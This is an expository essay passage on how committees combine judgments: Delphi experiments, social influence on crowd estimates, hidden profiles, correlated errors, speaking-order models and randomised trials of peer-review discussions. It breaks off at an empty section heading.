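Dalkey's team tested Delphi on students, using questions such as how many telephones there were in Africa in 1965. In one experiment, two groups of five each answered twenty questions, ten by discussion and ten through four rounds of questionnaires. The questionnaire median was closer to the truth on 13 questions, and the discussion group's answer was closer on 7. If the two methods were equally good, the questionnaires would do at least this well by chance about 13% of the time.

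A second experiment separated the effect of seeing a summary of the group's answers from the effect of talking. Twenty-three people answered twenty questions alone, saw the median and quartiles, and answered again. They then talked in groups of two or three and answered a third time. Seeing the summary made the overall median more accurate on 8 questions and less accurate on 4. Talking improved it on 9 and worsened it on 8.

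Dalkey concluded that discussion makes group estimates worse more often than not. His second experiment hardly supports that, since discussion helped about as often as it hurt. He also relied on a study by Campbell in which students forecast 16 economic figures. Delphi groups did better on 13 figures, and worse on 2, than groups that could use any method they liked. When the Delphi groups met face to face to settle on a joint answer, their estimates got worse in seven cases out of nine, while the informal groups' estimates improved in six out of nine. But both kinds of group had to reach a consensus, so the damage may have come from having to agree rather than from talking. IDEA, which came decades later, includes discussion but doesn't require consensus.

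Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested how people influence each other without talking. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12, seated them in separate cubicles and asked them factual questions about Switzerland, such as how many murders occurred there in 2006. Everyone answered each question five times, and the experimenters paid them only for accuracy. Between attempts, they saw nothing on some questions, the average of the group's previous answers on others, and every member's answers on the rest. When people could see other answers, their own converged and they became more confident, but the group's overall error did not fall significantly.

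An identity known as the diversity prediction theorem helps to explain the result. Write θ for the truth, xᵢ for each of the n estimates and x̄ for their average. Then

(θ − x̄)² = (1/n) Σ(θ − xᵢ)² − (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

The squared error of a group's average estimate equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates. Suppose three people estimate a quantity whose true value is 100, and they write 60, 80 and 130. The average is 90, so the group's squared error is 100. The members' squared errors average 967, and the variance is 867. Each person then sees the average and moves halfway towards it, which gives 75, 85 and 110. The members' squared errors now average 317, and the variance is 217. Every member is closer to the truth, but the average is still 90, so the group's squared error is still 100.

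If they move halfway twice more, they end up at about 86, 89 and 95, and the truth lies outside the range of their answers. A reader who took these for three independent opinions would be confident in a wrong answer. Lorenz and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they counted the estimates on each side of the truth. The smaller count, which can be at most six in a group of 12, was about one lower when people could see other answers.

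In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) challenged the idea that accurate groups need independent members. In *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, a dissertation that includes the same work, Becker (2018) noted that if the variance falls and the group's error stays the same, the members must have become more accurate. Another researcher had already reanalyzed the Zurich data and confirmed that the members did become more accurate. Whether this is a gain depends on how the answers are used. Hospitals that each choose their own treatment benefit when their individual judgments improve. But a committee that averages its members' answers could have averaged the first ones and kept their spread as a warning.

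In the new experiment, though, the group's answer improved too. Becker and colleagues recruited 1,360 people online and put most of them into networks of 40. Each person estimated a quantity from a picture, such as the calories in a plate of food, then twice saw the average estimate of the people they were connected to and revised their own. In some networks everyone had the same number of connections, while in others one person had far more than the rest. A control group revised without seeing anyone else's answers. The equal networks became more accurate, but the centralised ones were as likely to get worse as better, because the result depended on whether the central person pulled the others towards the truth.

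They attribute the gain in equal networks to a tendency for people further from the truth to revise more. In their model, a person's new estimate is α times their old one plus (1 − α) times the average of the estimates they can see. If everyone has the same α, the average of an equal network doesn't change, as when the three people above all moved halfway. Suppose instead that the person at 80, who is closest to the truth, moves only a fifth of the way to the average, to 82. The person at 130 moves halfway, to 110, and the person at 60, who is furthest off, moves all the way, to 90. The new average is 94, so the group's error falls from 10 to 6. This works even if nobody knows who is right, as long as people with better information are, on the whole, more reluctant to abandon it.

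Exchanging judgments does harm when the stubborn members of a committee are the worst informed, because the average judgment then moves away from the truth.

*Experimental evidence for structured information–sharing networks reducing medical errors* found the same pattern among clinicians assessing a patient's diagnosis. The less accurate clinicians made larger revisions, and assessments improved in networks with equal connections.

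Navajas and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, asked a live audience of 5,180 people in Buenos Aires to answer general-knowledge questions alone. People then discussed some of the questions in groups of five, for about a minute each, and agreed on an answer. The average of the groups' answers was more accurate than the average of the whole crowd's initial answers, even when only four groups were included.

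| | Lorenz and colleagues | Becker and colleagues | Navajas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of each group | 12 | 40 | 5 |
| What people exchanged | Everyone's numbers, or their average | Average number of direct contacts | Spoken arguments |
| Chances to revise | Four | Two | One joint answer, then one private revision |
| Group's answer afterwards | No significant change | Better if connections were equal | Better when averaged over several groups |

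Several differences between the designs, including sample size, could explain the results. Lorenz and colleagues found no gain, but they had only 12 groups, and Becker argues from simulations based on their data that this was too few to detect the improvement the model predicts.

The questions also differed. The Zurich students' guesses varied so widely that a few huge ones dominated the average. Their first estimates of Switzerland's population density averaged 2,644 people per square kilometre, but the true figure was 184. The average was closer to the truth than an individual's own first estimate only 21% of the time, yet on a third of the questions students saw nothing else between attempts. Seeing the inflated average may have helped slightly, because Lorenz and colleagues scored each group by its geometric mean, which gives less weight to huge guesses and tended to be too low. The inflated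 average pulled it up towards the truth. Showing people every answer may not have made much difference. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information*, directly compared showing every answer with showing only the average and found similar gains in accuracy.

Unlike the others, the groups in Buenos Aires also heard reasons. People can check a claim such as "the Eiffel Tower has about a hundred floors' worth of steel" against what they know, but a bare number gives them nothing to check. Because the groups did not hear one another, their errors were partly independent, and averaging across groups cancelled some of them. A single discussion among all 5,180 people might have produced quite a different result.

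*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) studied judges who had to pick one of two competing statements, which is closer to a vote on approval than estimating a quantity is. Debate helped the human judges correct themselves but did not help weaker AI models. The researchers cited the one-minute discussions in Buenos Aires to support their design. The result is further evidence that arguments help, though it doesn't bear on whether people should see one another's bare verdicts.

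In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) tried to reconcile the conflicting findings by reanalysing four experiments with 2,885 participants. They found that groups do better with equal influence among members when the initial estimates cluster symmetrically, but better with some members having more influence than others when a few estimates are enormous.

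An example helps explain the second finding. Suppose the truth is 100, nine people say 100 and the tenth says 10,000. The average is 1,090. If one of the ten, chosen at random, gets a third of the weight and the average gets the rest, the result is 760 nine times out of ten, which is still bad but closer to the truth. One time in ten it is 4,060. A dominant member thus usually limits the damage that a wild guess does to the average. The median does so more reliably, and here it is exactly 100. The finding is therefore more a reason to avoid plain averages for skewed quantities than a reason to let somebody dominate. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so equal influence is probably safer for them.

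### Facts that never come up

All these experiments scored people's answers without examining the facts behind them, which can hide a serious problem. Suppose three panel members are choosing between options A and B. Four facts favour B, and everyone knows all four. Six facts favour A, but each member knows only two of them, and no two members know the same ones. All ten facts matter equally. Anyone who knew all ten would choose A, but each member knows four facts for B and only two for A, so all three privately write down B.

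The first round is then unanimous and wrong, even though no member has influenced another. Averaging the judgments does not help, because it counts each shared fact three times and each private fact once, so the shared facts outweigh the private ones twelve to six. Simultaneous voting fails for the same reason. This could not happen in the cascade model, where each member's private evidence was a single signal that an honest vote revealed completely. Here an honest vote reveals only that a member's private facts didn't outweigh the shared ones.

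In what psychologists call a hidden profile, the information favoring the best option is divided among a group's members. Garold Stasser and William Titus first studied this in 1985, when they had groups of four students choose among three candidates for student president. When every member had read all the information, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. When the experimenters had divided his good points among the members, fewer than a quarter of the groups did. The members of these groups could have pooled all the information by talking, but they mostly discussed what they all already knew.

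Shared facts come up more often partly because more people can mention them, as Stasser and Titus later pointed out. Suppose each member mentions each fact they know with probability 0.3. On a panel of three, a fact that everyone knows comes up with probability 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, while a fact that only one member knows comes up 30% of the time. On a panel of nine, the figures are 96% and 30%. A larger committee therefore spends even more of its time on facts everyone already knows. Preferences make this worse, because people who already favour B tend to bring up points for B and find fault with points against it.

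A 2012 meta-analysis by Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies with 3,189 groups. Groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information. They mentioned more shared facts than private ones, by two standard deviations, a very large difference for psychology. Groups that mentioned more of their private facts made better decisions. Whether they met in person or communicated by computer made no difference.

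However, the experimenters had arranged the facts to mislead. On a real committee, what one member knows privately may well support the same choice as what everyone knows, and then little is lost if it never comes up. The meta-analysis shows how badly groups do when a hidden profile exists, but it doesn't show how often hidden profiles occur.

Collecting private verdicts is not enough, and showing them too early may do harm. Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt found in 2010 that people who learned one another's preferences at the start of a discussion paid less attention to the information exchanged and made worse decisions. Delphi and IDEA both show people the group's estimates before anything else. A committee that suspects its members know different things could collect the verdicts but keep them sealed until members have written down and discussed the facts they are relying on. The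 nominal group technique follows roughly this order, starting with lists of ideas and ending with scoring.

### Mistakes that several judges share

Shared facts also limit what a committee can gain by adding members. Suppose each of n judges makes an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The sum of the errors has n variances of σ² each and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ² each. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

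σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

We can think of each judge's error as the sum of a part shared by all the judges and an individual part. When ρ is 0.3, the shared part makes up 30% of the variance. Averaging shrinks the individual part towards zero but does not change the shared part.

For ten judges, the formula gives 0.37σ², the same as for about 2.7 independent judges. In general, n judges with correlation ρ are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, and never to more than 1/ρ.

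Number of independent judges that a correlated panel is worth:

| Judges on the panel | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 25 | 7.4 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

Collecting judgments in private prevents people from copying each other's errors, but they can still make similar errors independently. In the Zurich experiment, before students had seen anyone else's answers, the geometric mean of their estimates was too low on all six questions, by between 12% and 55%. They put the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy at 338 kilometres, when it is 734. Dalkey found a similar pattern at RAND. The group's errors were larger than expected if answers had scattered randomly around the truth, so the students must have been wrong in the same direction.

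The formula also shows when discussion helps. Talking tends to make each judge more accurate, which lowers σ², but also makes the judges more alike, which raises ρ. If ten judges' errors have a correlation of 0.1 and discussion halves the variance of each judge's error, their average improves if the correlation afterwards is below about 0.31 and gets worse above that. An organiser who keeps the estimates from before and after discussion, and eventually learns the right answers, can find out whether discussion makes a committee's average more accurate.

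A panel can also gain accuracy without adding judges if its members share less data and fewer methods. Suppose the ten judges work as two teams of five, with separate data and methods, so that errors have a correlation of 0.3 within a team and zero between teams. The average of all ten is then as accurate as the average of 4.5 independent judges, up from 2.7. Real teams would seldom be completely independent of each other, so the gain would be smaller. Even so, a second source of data may improve accuracy more than adding 15 members who have read the same file. At a correlation of 0.3, going from ten judges to 25 raises the equivalent number of independent judges only from 2.7 to 3.0.

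### Banning talk when the committee wants something else

So far, the committee members and the person who uses their answer have wanted the same thing. In *Should straw polls be banned?*, Ali and Bohren (2019) asked whether someone should stop a committee she appoints from talking before it votes if its priorities differ from hers. Their example is a university dean who lets a committee of economists decide whether to hire another economist. Both want to hire good candidates and turn down bad ones, but the committee minds a bad hire less than the dean does. Talking would let the members pool what they know and then all vote the same way.

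Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be good or bad, and each of three committee members has a signal that is right 70% of the time. The committee wants to hire if at least two signals are favourable, but the dean wants to hire only if all three are. She counts a bad hire as a loss of 0.8 and a missed good one as 0.2. If the members can talk, they pool their signals and all vote yes whenever two are favourable, so requiring a unanimous vote doesn't help the dean. Her expected loss is 0.108.

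Now suppose the dean bans talk and requires unanimity. The members can no longer share their signals, but they can still agree on a plan beforehand. Their best plan is for one member to always vote yes, which removes one of the three vetoes, while the other two vote with their signals. The ban lowers the dean's expected loss to 0.087, but she could get the same result by appointing two members and letting them talk freely.

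Ali and Bohren prove that this holds generally in their model. If the dean can choose both the size of the committee and the number of yes votes required, and the members coordinate on the plan that suits them best, she gains nothing from banning talk. The ban can help her if she cannot change the committee's size, as the example shows. It can also help if the voting rule gives some members more power than others, or if the members can't agree on who will automatically vote yes. In that last case, with the committee's own priorities set at a middling level, each member always votes yes on a favourable signal and does so about 6.5% of the time on an unfavourable one. The dean's loss is then 0.079, lower than any she could get by letting them talk.

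The result shows that a conflict of interest is a weaker reason to ban discussion before a vote than it seems, at least for someone who can decide how many people to appoint. An official whose panel size is set by law has a better case for a ban. The result does not show that discussion is harmless, because the model leaves out most of what goes wrong in meetings. Its members all want the same thing, tell one another the truth and forget nothing, so no facts stay hidden and nobody defers to a loud colleague.

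## Letting the least senior speak first

A committee that discusses a decision before making it cannot keep every opinion private, but it can choose who speaks first. Under an anti-seniority rule, the most junior members speak first, so they give their opinions before hearing those of their superiors.

The rule is at least as old as the Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law from about 200 CE. Under the Mishnah, judges in most cases give their opinions in order, starting with the greatest. In capital cases they begin "from the side", where the least senior judges sit. According to Sefaria's *English Explanation of Mishnah Sanhedrin.4.2*, this keeps the eldest judge from unduly influencing the youngest. Later rabbis found support in a verse of Exodus, which they read as a ban on contradicting a master, through a play on the Hebrew words for "dispute" and "master". OU Torah's *Sanhedrin* explains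 that if the greatest judge spoke first and leaned towards conviction, the lesser judges would not disagree with him.

Some courts seem to have gone further than the Mishnah required. The commentary *Sanhedrin 36a-b* (2017) notes that a rabbi called Rav remembered speaking first in the court of Rabbi Yehuda HaNasi, at a time when courts no longer heard capital cases. Hadran's *Sanhedrin 36* mentions another old rule for capital cases, which counts a teacher and his student as one vote because the teacher has influenced the student's opinion. In modern terms, the rule treats their errors as perfectly correlated. Letting the student speak first would not help, since his teacher has already influenced him.

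The US Supreme Court does the opposite when its justices meet to discuss a case. *The Oxford Companion to the Supreme Court of the United States* reported in 1992 that the chief justice speaks first and the others follow in descending order of seniority. The justices used to vote afterwards in ascending order, reportedly to protect the newer ones from pressure by their seniors, but by 1992 their opening comments usually made a separate vote unnecessary. The Articles of War of 1806 also required members of American courts-martial to vote beginning with "the youngest in commission", but the Uniform Code of Military Justice now requires a secret written ballot.

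### How a strong speaker silences weaker ones

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2001), in *Information aggregation in debate*, worked out which speaking order draws the most information out of a committee. In their model, experts advise a decision-maker who must choose between two options. Each expert has a private signal, and everyone knows how accurate each expert's signals tend to be. Each expert speaks once, in front of all the others. The truth comes out later, and the outside world judges each expert by whether she recommended the right option. Experts care only about their resulting reputation.

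An expert in this position recommends the option she thinks is more likely to be right, given her signal and what she has heard. Her recommendation therefore reveals her signal only if the group's opinion is balanced enough for the signal to change which option she favors. If her signals are right with probability r, she is believable as long as the group gives neither option a probability above r.

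Suppose an expert's private signal is right two times in three, and earlier speakers have made approval 80% likely to be correct. If her signal favours rejection, she still thinks approval is 67% likely to be correct. Her signal is therefore probably wrong, and reporting it would probably make her look badly informed, so she recommends approval whatever her signal is. The third panel member in the basic cascade model does the same, but out of a desire to be right rather than to look well informed.

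An expert who is right 75% of the time has 3 to 1 odds of being right, so her private signal multiplies or divides the group's odds by three. Others can believe that her stated opinion reflects that signal until the group's odds exceed 3 to 1 in either direction.

A committee of three starts at even odds, with two junior members who are each right 68% of the time and a chair who is right 72% of the time. If the chair speaks first, she moves the odds to about 2.6 to 1. Each junior's own signal carries odds of only 2.1 to 1, so both agree with her whatever their own signals, and the committee is right 72% of the time, as if she had decided alone. If the juniors speak first, both reveal their signals. When they disagree, the chair decides. When they agree, she follows them even if her own signal differs, because their combined odds of 4.5 to 1 outweigh it. With this order, the committee is right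 77.6% of the time.

This is the best case for the anti-seniority rule, and in the model it holds for any committee of three that starts at even odds. If the most accurate member's signal outweighs all the others combined, the rule doesn't change the decision, because only her signal matters and she is believable at any point in the speaking order.

### How junior members silence a stronger one

With four members, agreement among the juniors can also harm the decision. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's example, experts A, B, C and D are right with probability 5/8, 9/14, 25/34 and 5/6 (about 63%, 64%, 74% and 83%). Their odds of being right are 5/3, 9/5, 25/9 and 5. Suppose the signals of A, B and C favour approval and D's favours rejection. Someone who saw all four signals would multiply the first three odds to get 25/3, then divide by D's odds of 5. The evidence as a whole therefore favours approval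 by 5 to 3.

If the experts speak in order of increasing accuracy, A and B together bring the odds to 3 to 1 for approval. C's odds are about 2.8 to 1, slightly too low to reverse that, so C would recommend approval with either signal and the others learn nothing from the recommendation. D's odds of 5 to 1 are high enough that D's recommendation reveals D's signal, which shifts the group's odds to 5 to 3 against approval, and the committee rejects. If D speaks third instead, C's signal can still change the decision when C speaks last.

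| Speaker | Odds after speaking, least accurate first | Odds after speaking, D moved to third place |
|---|---|---|
| First | A: 5 to 3 for approval | A: 5 to 3 for approval |
| Second | B: 3 to 1 for approval | B: 3 to 1 for approval |
| Third | C: no change | D: 5 to 3 against |
| Fourth | D: 5 to 3 against | C: 5 to 3 for approval |
| Decision | Reject | Approve |

Taken together, the four signals favour the same option as D's signal unless the other three all disagree with D, which happens in about 8% of cases. A committee that knew all four signals would follow this rule and be right 85.3% of the time. The order A, B, D, C achieves this. The junior-first order is right 83.3% of the time, the same as D would manage alone. Letting D, the most senior member, speak first also gives 83.3%, because nobody who speaks after D is believable, so hearing the juniors first is no better in this committee.

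Ottaviani and Sørensen suggest a modified rule. The chair starts with the least accurate member and works upwards, but skips anyone whom the earlier speakers might silence. If this happens only once, as with C in the example, the person skipped speaks last and the committee loses nothing that matters.

The modified rule requires the chair to know each member's accuracy very precisely. If C were right 76% of the time instead of 74%, C could speak third and the ordinary junior-first order would work perfectly. No chair knows her colleagues' accuracy to within two percentage points, and seniority is only a rough guide to it. A chair who did know could ask everyone to report privately and weight the reports herself. Ottaviani and Sørensen acknowledge that when a committee starts at even odds, simultaneous reports lose nothing, whatever the members' accuracies.

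### Committees that no order can help

For any four experts who start at even odds, some speaking order leads to the best decision, but which one depends on their accuracies. With five or more, there may be no such order. Suppose five members are right 68%, 69%, 70%, 71% and 72% of the time. The two best have combined odds of about 6 to 1 and the three weakest about 11 to 1, so any three members outweigh any two. Any two also outweigh any one. Once the first two speakers agree, no later speaker's signal is strong enough to be believed on its own against them, even if all three later signals point the other way. A chair could not avoid this by choosing each speaker based on what the earlier ones said.

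Many expert panels are probably closer to this case than to the example with A, B, C and D, since organisers tend to appoint people of similar standing. The loss is modest with five members but grows with committee size, as it does on the panel that voted in turn.

Improving one member's accuracy can even make the committee less accurate. Suppose A, B, C, D and E are right about 69%, 69%, 73%, 77% and 80% of the time, and D and E together just outweigh the other three. The chair has D and E speak first, then B. If D and E disagree and B sides with E, the opinions so far are just too weak to override C's own judgment. If B becomes slightly more accurate, they do override it, and C simply goes along with the group. The chair can avoid this by having A speak third instead, but if A also improves slightly, no order avoids the problem. Even the best order then lowers the committee's accuracy by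 about 0.6 percentage points, which is more than the improvements added if they were small enough. This is more a curiosity than a reason to appoint weaker experts, but it shows that small differences in accuracy can matter a lot when each speaker hears the earlier ones.

### When opinion already leans one way

These committees all started at even odds. Real committees often lean one way before anyone speaks, for example because a staff report has recommended approval. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that this can change how the procedures rank.

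Suppose everyone on a two-person panel initially thinks approval is 70% likely to be right. The junior member's private signal is right 65% of the time and the senior member's 75%. If the junior member speaks first, she recommends approval whatever her signal, because it is too weak to outweigh the initial estimate. The decision then depends on the senior member's signal and is right 75% of the time. Simultaneous reports give the same result, because the junior member still knows the initial estimate.

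The odds start at 7 to 3 for approval. If the senior member speaks first and favours rejection, they become 9 to 7 against. These odds are close enough for the junior member's signal to change the decision, so she reveals it. If the senior member favours approval, the junior member's signal could not have changed the decision anyway. With this speaking order, the panel is right 78.5% of the time. Ottaviani and Sørensen infer that the best procedure may be to let a few people speak openly until opinion is close to balanced, and then collect the remaining reports simultaneously.

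The result depends on the junior member hiding her signal to look well informed. If she cared only about the panel's decision, she would report it honestly in any order. The result still points to a risk in briefing a panel with a recommended answer before asking for independent judgments. Even if members give their judgments simultaneously, those judgments may contain little beyond the briefing.

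Ottaviani and Sørensen mention that calling on someone with a known interest in the unpopular option can also restart a one-sided discussion. Such a person may reveal contrary evidence when a neutral expert would go along with the group. An extreme partisan would not help, because she would argue for the same option whatever her evidence.

In a model where experts know how good they are, speaking in turn can work better than reporting simultaneously, as it can in Wiedman's model. This is because an expert who contradicts the previous speaker is more likely to be a good one.

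A later thesis, *Information aggregation and the order of speech*, analyses two experts of unequal skill who care only about their careers. It concludes that hearing the senior expert before the junior one generally works better than the reverse, and that letting them choose when to speak works better than either. This fits the two-person example above but not the committee of three, where the chair gave her opinion early and silenced two people who together knew more than she did. The case for hearing juniors first therefore depends on having several of them.

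### Speaking order in real meetings

David Broniatowski led a study of the FDA's advisory panel on heart and circulatory devices. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior on Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees?* used transcripts from 1997 to 2005 to examine non-unanimous votes on whether to approve a device. Members spoke in an order set by their seats, and those who spoke later were more often in the minority. This was true in meetings where members voted in turn and, with weaker statistical support, in those where they voted at the same time, which did not become standard FDA practice until 2007.

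A simple cascade would produce the opposite pattern, because late voters would join whichever side was already ahead. If nine people with 70% accurate signals vote in turn, the first ends up in the minority 21% of the time, the fifth less than 4% of the time and the ninth never. Persuasion during the discussion is a likelier explanation. An early speaker can win over undecided colleagues, so her view tends to become the majority view. The last speaker may have equally good arguments but find few people left to convince. If so, simultaneous voting does not remove the advantage of speaking early, and an anti-seniority rule would give that advantage to the junior members.

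However, the FDA probably did not assign seats at random. If it tended to put certain kinds of members, such as temporary members or statisticians, at the end of the table, a difference in their views could explain the pattern even if speaking order had no effect.

Laboratory groups often adopt the first proposal they hear. *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) describes a 1987 experiment by McGuire and colleagues in which the first solution proposed predicted the group's decision better than the average of the opinions members had given beforehand. But people in that experiment chose when to speak, and someone assertive enough to go first may also be assertive enough to get their way. In 1992, Weisband picked the first proposer at random in some groups, and these proposers had much less influence than people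 who had volunteered. However, her groups knew that the choice was random and may have taken the first proposal less seriously for that reason.

The trial by Stelmakh and colleagues at ICML 2020, a large machine learning conference, avoided both problems. Three or four reviewers typically score each paper there from 1 to 6 and write a review before discussing the paper online. The researchers chose 1,544 borderline papers whose reviewers disagreed and randomly divided them into two groups. For one group, the organisers asked the most favourable reviewer to start the discussion and later asked the least favourable one to contribute. For the other, they reversed the order. They asked both reviewers to take part so that the groups would differ only in who spoke first. The reviewers did not know about the experiment.

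| | Most favourable reviewer asked to start | Least favourable reviewer asked to start |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 755 | 789 |
| Most favourable reviewer did start | 53% | 9% |
| Least favourable reviewer did start | 15% | 59% |
| Average initial score from whichever reviewer started | 4.03 | 2.76 |
| Change in the average score of all reviewers | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Papers accepted | 21% | 25% |

If the first speaker swayed the others, papers in the first group, whose most favourable reviewer was asked to start, should have done better. They did slightly worse, and Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) report in the published version that the difference could easily be due to chance. Their margin of error rules out an advantage of more than about one percentage point from the request. Many reviewers ignored the request, so the effect of actually starting could be a little over twice that, but it would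 still be small.

The reviewers did influence one another. After the discussion, their scores moved closer together by the same amount in both groups, and the reviewer who had started the discussion moved towards the others' average. Such agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. Stelmakh and colleagues cite an earlier study of reviews of hospital care, in which discussion made the two members of a pair agree more with each other but no more with other pairs.

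This trial is good evidence that a committee which collects written judgments first need not worry much about who speaks first afterwards, but it provides little evidence about committees that start by talking. The ICML reviewers had all written down their judgments, and could read one another's, before the discussion opened. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, a strong early speaker does harm because the others then never reveal what they know, whereas these reviewers had already revealed much of what they knew. The trial also did not test an anti-seniority rule, because the organisers chose the first speaker by score and the reviewers could not see one another's names.

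A later trial tested what happens when people can see who is senior. In *A randomized controlled trial on anonymizing reviewers to each other*, Rastogi, Song and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned papers and reviewers at UAI 2022, another artificial intelligence conference, to discussions with or without names. They counted professors and other established researchers as senior, and graduate students and postdoctoral researchers as junior. For each paper with both kinds of reviewer, they checked whose initial score was closest to the final decision, meaning the highest score if the paper was accepted and the lowest if it was not.

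With names visible, the reviewers closest to the final decision were all senior on 50% of the papers and all junior on 25%. With names hidden, the figures were 40% and 29%. The shift towards senior reviewers was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). Junior reviewers posted about as often in both conditions, with 0.57 posts per paper when names were visible and 0.58 when they were hidden, while senior reviewers posted less when names were visible. The official who made the final recommendation could see the names in both conditions, so the difference probably arose in how the reviewers responded to one another. The trial had no independent measure of which papers deserved acceptance, so it cannot show whether the extra deference made decisions worse.

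When a committee works in writing, hiding names addresses deference to rank more directly than changing the speaking order does, and nobody has to estimate how accurate each member is. When members meet in person and know who is in charge, the chair can at least withhold her opinion until the others have given theirs.

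## Publishing the evidence behind a judgment

The procedures described so far control whose judgments people see and when, but they don't add any information to the judgments. A panel member who says only "approve" doesn't reveal how sure she is, what convinced her or whether anything worried her. Colleagues who decide after her have to guess all this from one word. In a cascade they can't infer any of it, because she would have said "approve" whatever her evidence was. They would know more if she gave a probability, her reasons or her data.

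### What a finer report adds

In the basic model, an exact probability is enough because it shows which signal the speaker holds. Real committees tend to offer a scale with a few points. Bikhchandani and colleagues examined how fine the scale has to be. In their example, each person in a queue picks a number from an evenly spaced set between 0 and 1, where 1 means that approval is certainly right. The person loses the square of the distance between the chosen number and the truth, so the best pick is the number nearest to what they believe.

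Suppose signals are right 70% of the time and people answer on a five-point scale (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1). The first person puts the chance that approval is right at either 70% or 30%, so she picks 0.75 or 0.25, and everyone can tell which signal she had. People continue to reveal their signals until one side leads by four, whereas with a yes-or-no choice they stop at a lead of two. The queue settles on the wrong end of the scale about 3.3% of the time, compared with 15.5% for the wrong answer in a yes-or-no choice.

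A three-point scale, however, gives a worse result than a two-point scale. Someone who is 70% sure is closer to 0.5 than to 1, so the first person picks 0.5 whatever her signal is. The second person learns nothing from that choice and also picks 0.5, as does everyone else. Similarly, a committee that adds "undecided" to "approve" and "reject" may get a series of undecided votes if its members fear confident mistakes. Very weak signals need a very fine scale. When signals are right only 51% of the time, even 49 points do no better than three, because a belief of 51% still rounds to 0.5.

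A probability shows how far the evidence moved someone, but not what the evidence was. Suppose two members start from even odds and each reports 80%. If they relied on separate studies, the combined probability is 94% (odds of 16 to 1), but if they read the same study, it is still 80%. The reported numbers are identical in both cases, but a sentence of explanation from each member would show which case applies.

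Raw data can show what even a good explanation leaves out, because people can only explain what they noticed. For example, a reviewer might write that four patients in a trial developed liver damage, and a colleague with the patients' records might see that all four were also taking the same second drug. Reading the records takes time, so most committees will need the explanation as well.

### One contrary signal in a long queue

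A public test result that contradicts a cascade can end it, and so can a member who discloses her own signal. If the third panel member approves but writes in a note that her own evidence favored rejection, the fourth member will reject if his evidence does too.

Suppose the first person in the first cascade writes a note saying which way her signal pointed, but nobody else does, even if another cascade forms later. If the cascade is wrong, her signal contradicts it 70% of the time, and the right answer then wins in 59% of those cases. If the cascade is right, her signal contradicts it only 30% of the time, and the right answer still wins in 95% of those cases. Overall, her note reduces the chance of a wrong outcome from 15.5% to 10.3%. She still makes the choice she thinks best, whereas the people in a blind first group inform everyone else by making worse choices themselves.

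### How little people need to pass on

Schoenebeck, Su and Subramanian (2018), in *Social Learning with Questions*, asked how little information people would have to pass on for a queue to eventually reach the truth. They kept the two-option model, in which everyone sees all the earlier choices, and let each person privately ask their immediate predecessor one yes-or-no question. A designer writes a "question guidebook" in advance that specifies what each person should ask, given their place in the queue, the choices so far and their own signal. Schoenebeck and colleagues proved that, with the right guidebook, the chance of a correct choice approaches certainty as the queue grows.

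The panel example shows how a member can test a cascade by asking a question. After two approvals, the third member approves whatever her signal. If the fourth member's signal favours rejection, he asks the third whether hers did too. If she says yes, the evidence is tied and he rejects. Both members receive signals favouring rejection 49% of the time when approval is wrong, and 9% of the time when it is right.

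If he approves instead, the cascade has survived a test that 91% of correct cascades would survive but only 51% of wrong ones would, so the people after him become more confident in approval, going from 84.5% to about 91%. One predecessor with a contrary signal is then no longer enough to change anyone's mind. Somebody further back would need to hear about a longer run of contrary signals, but she can ask only one person one question, so the next test is harder to set up.

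The guidebook solves this by having the people between tests keep a running record of whether two people in a row have held signals that agree with the cascade since the last test. They each ask a question to update it, though the answer can't change most of their own choices. Someone whose signal contradicts the cascade asks whether the record is still free of such pairs. Someone whose signal agrees asks whether it is free of pairs and the predecessor's signal was contrary, because two agreeing signals in a row would make a pair. Pairs are more common when the cascade is right, so the cascade passes the next test if there has been one. If there hasn't, and both the tester and the person before her hold contrary signals, she breaks the cascade.

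The tests must become rarer, or every correct cascade would eventually fail one by bad luck, but not so quickly that some wrong cascades never fail. If h⁺ₖ is the chance that the k-th test breaks a wrong cascade and h⁻ₖ is the chance that it breaks a correct one, the sum of the h⁺ₖ over all tests must be infinite and the sum of the h⁻ₖ finite. For example, if these chances were 1/k and 1/k² from the second test onwards, every wrong cascade would eventually break, but half of the correct ones would last forever. Whenever a cascade breaks, people go back to following their own signals until a new one forms, and the new one is more likely to be right than wrong. Eventually, a correct cascade forms that no test ever breaks.

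Schoenebeck and colleagues assume that people answer truthfully, noting that someone who has already chosen can't gain from lying. They also assume that asking is free, and that people who have nothing to gain from an answer will still ask to help those behind them. Everyone must know the guidebook and how accurate the signals are. The proof doesn't establish how long the queue takes to reach the truth. A committee is unlikely to run such a scheme. A panel of twelve would finish before it had much effect, and its members could more easily ask one another directly what they saw.

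### Advice and action in the laboratory

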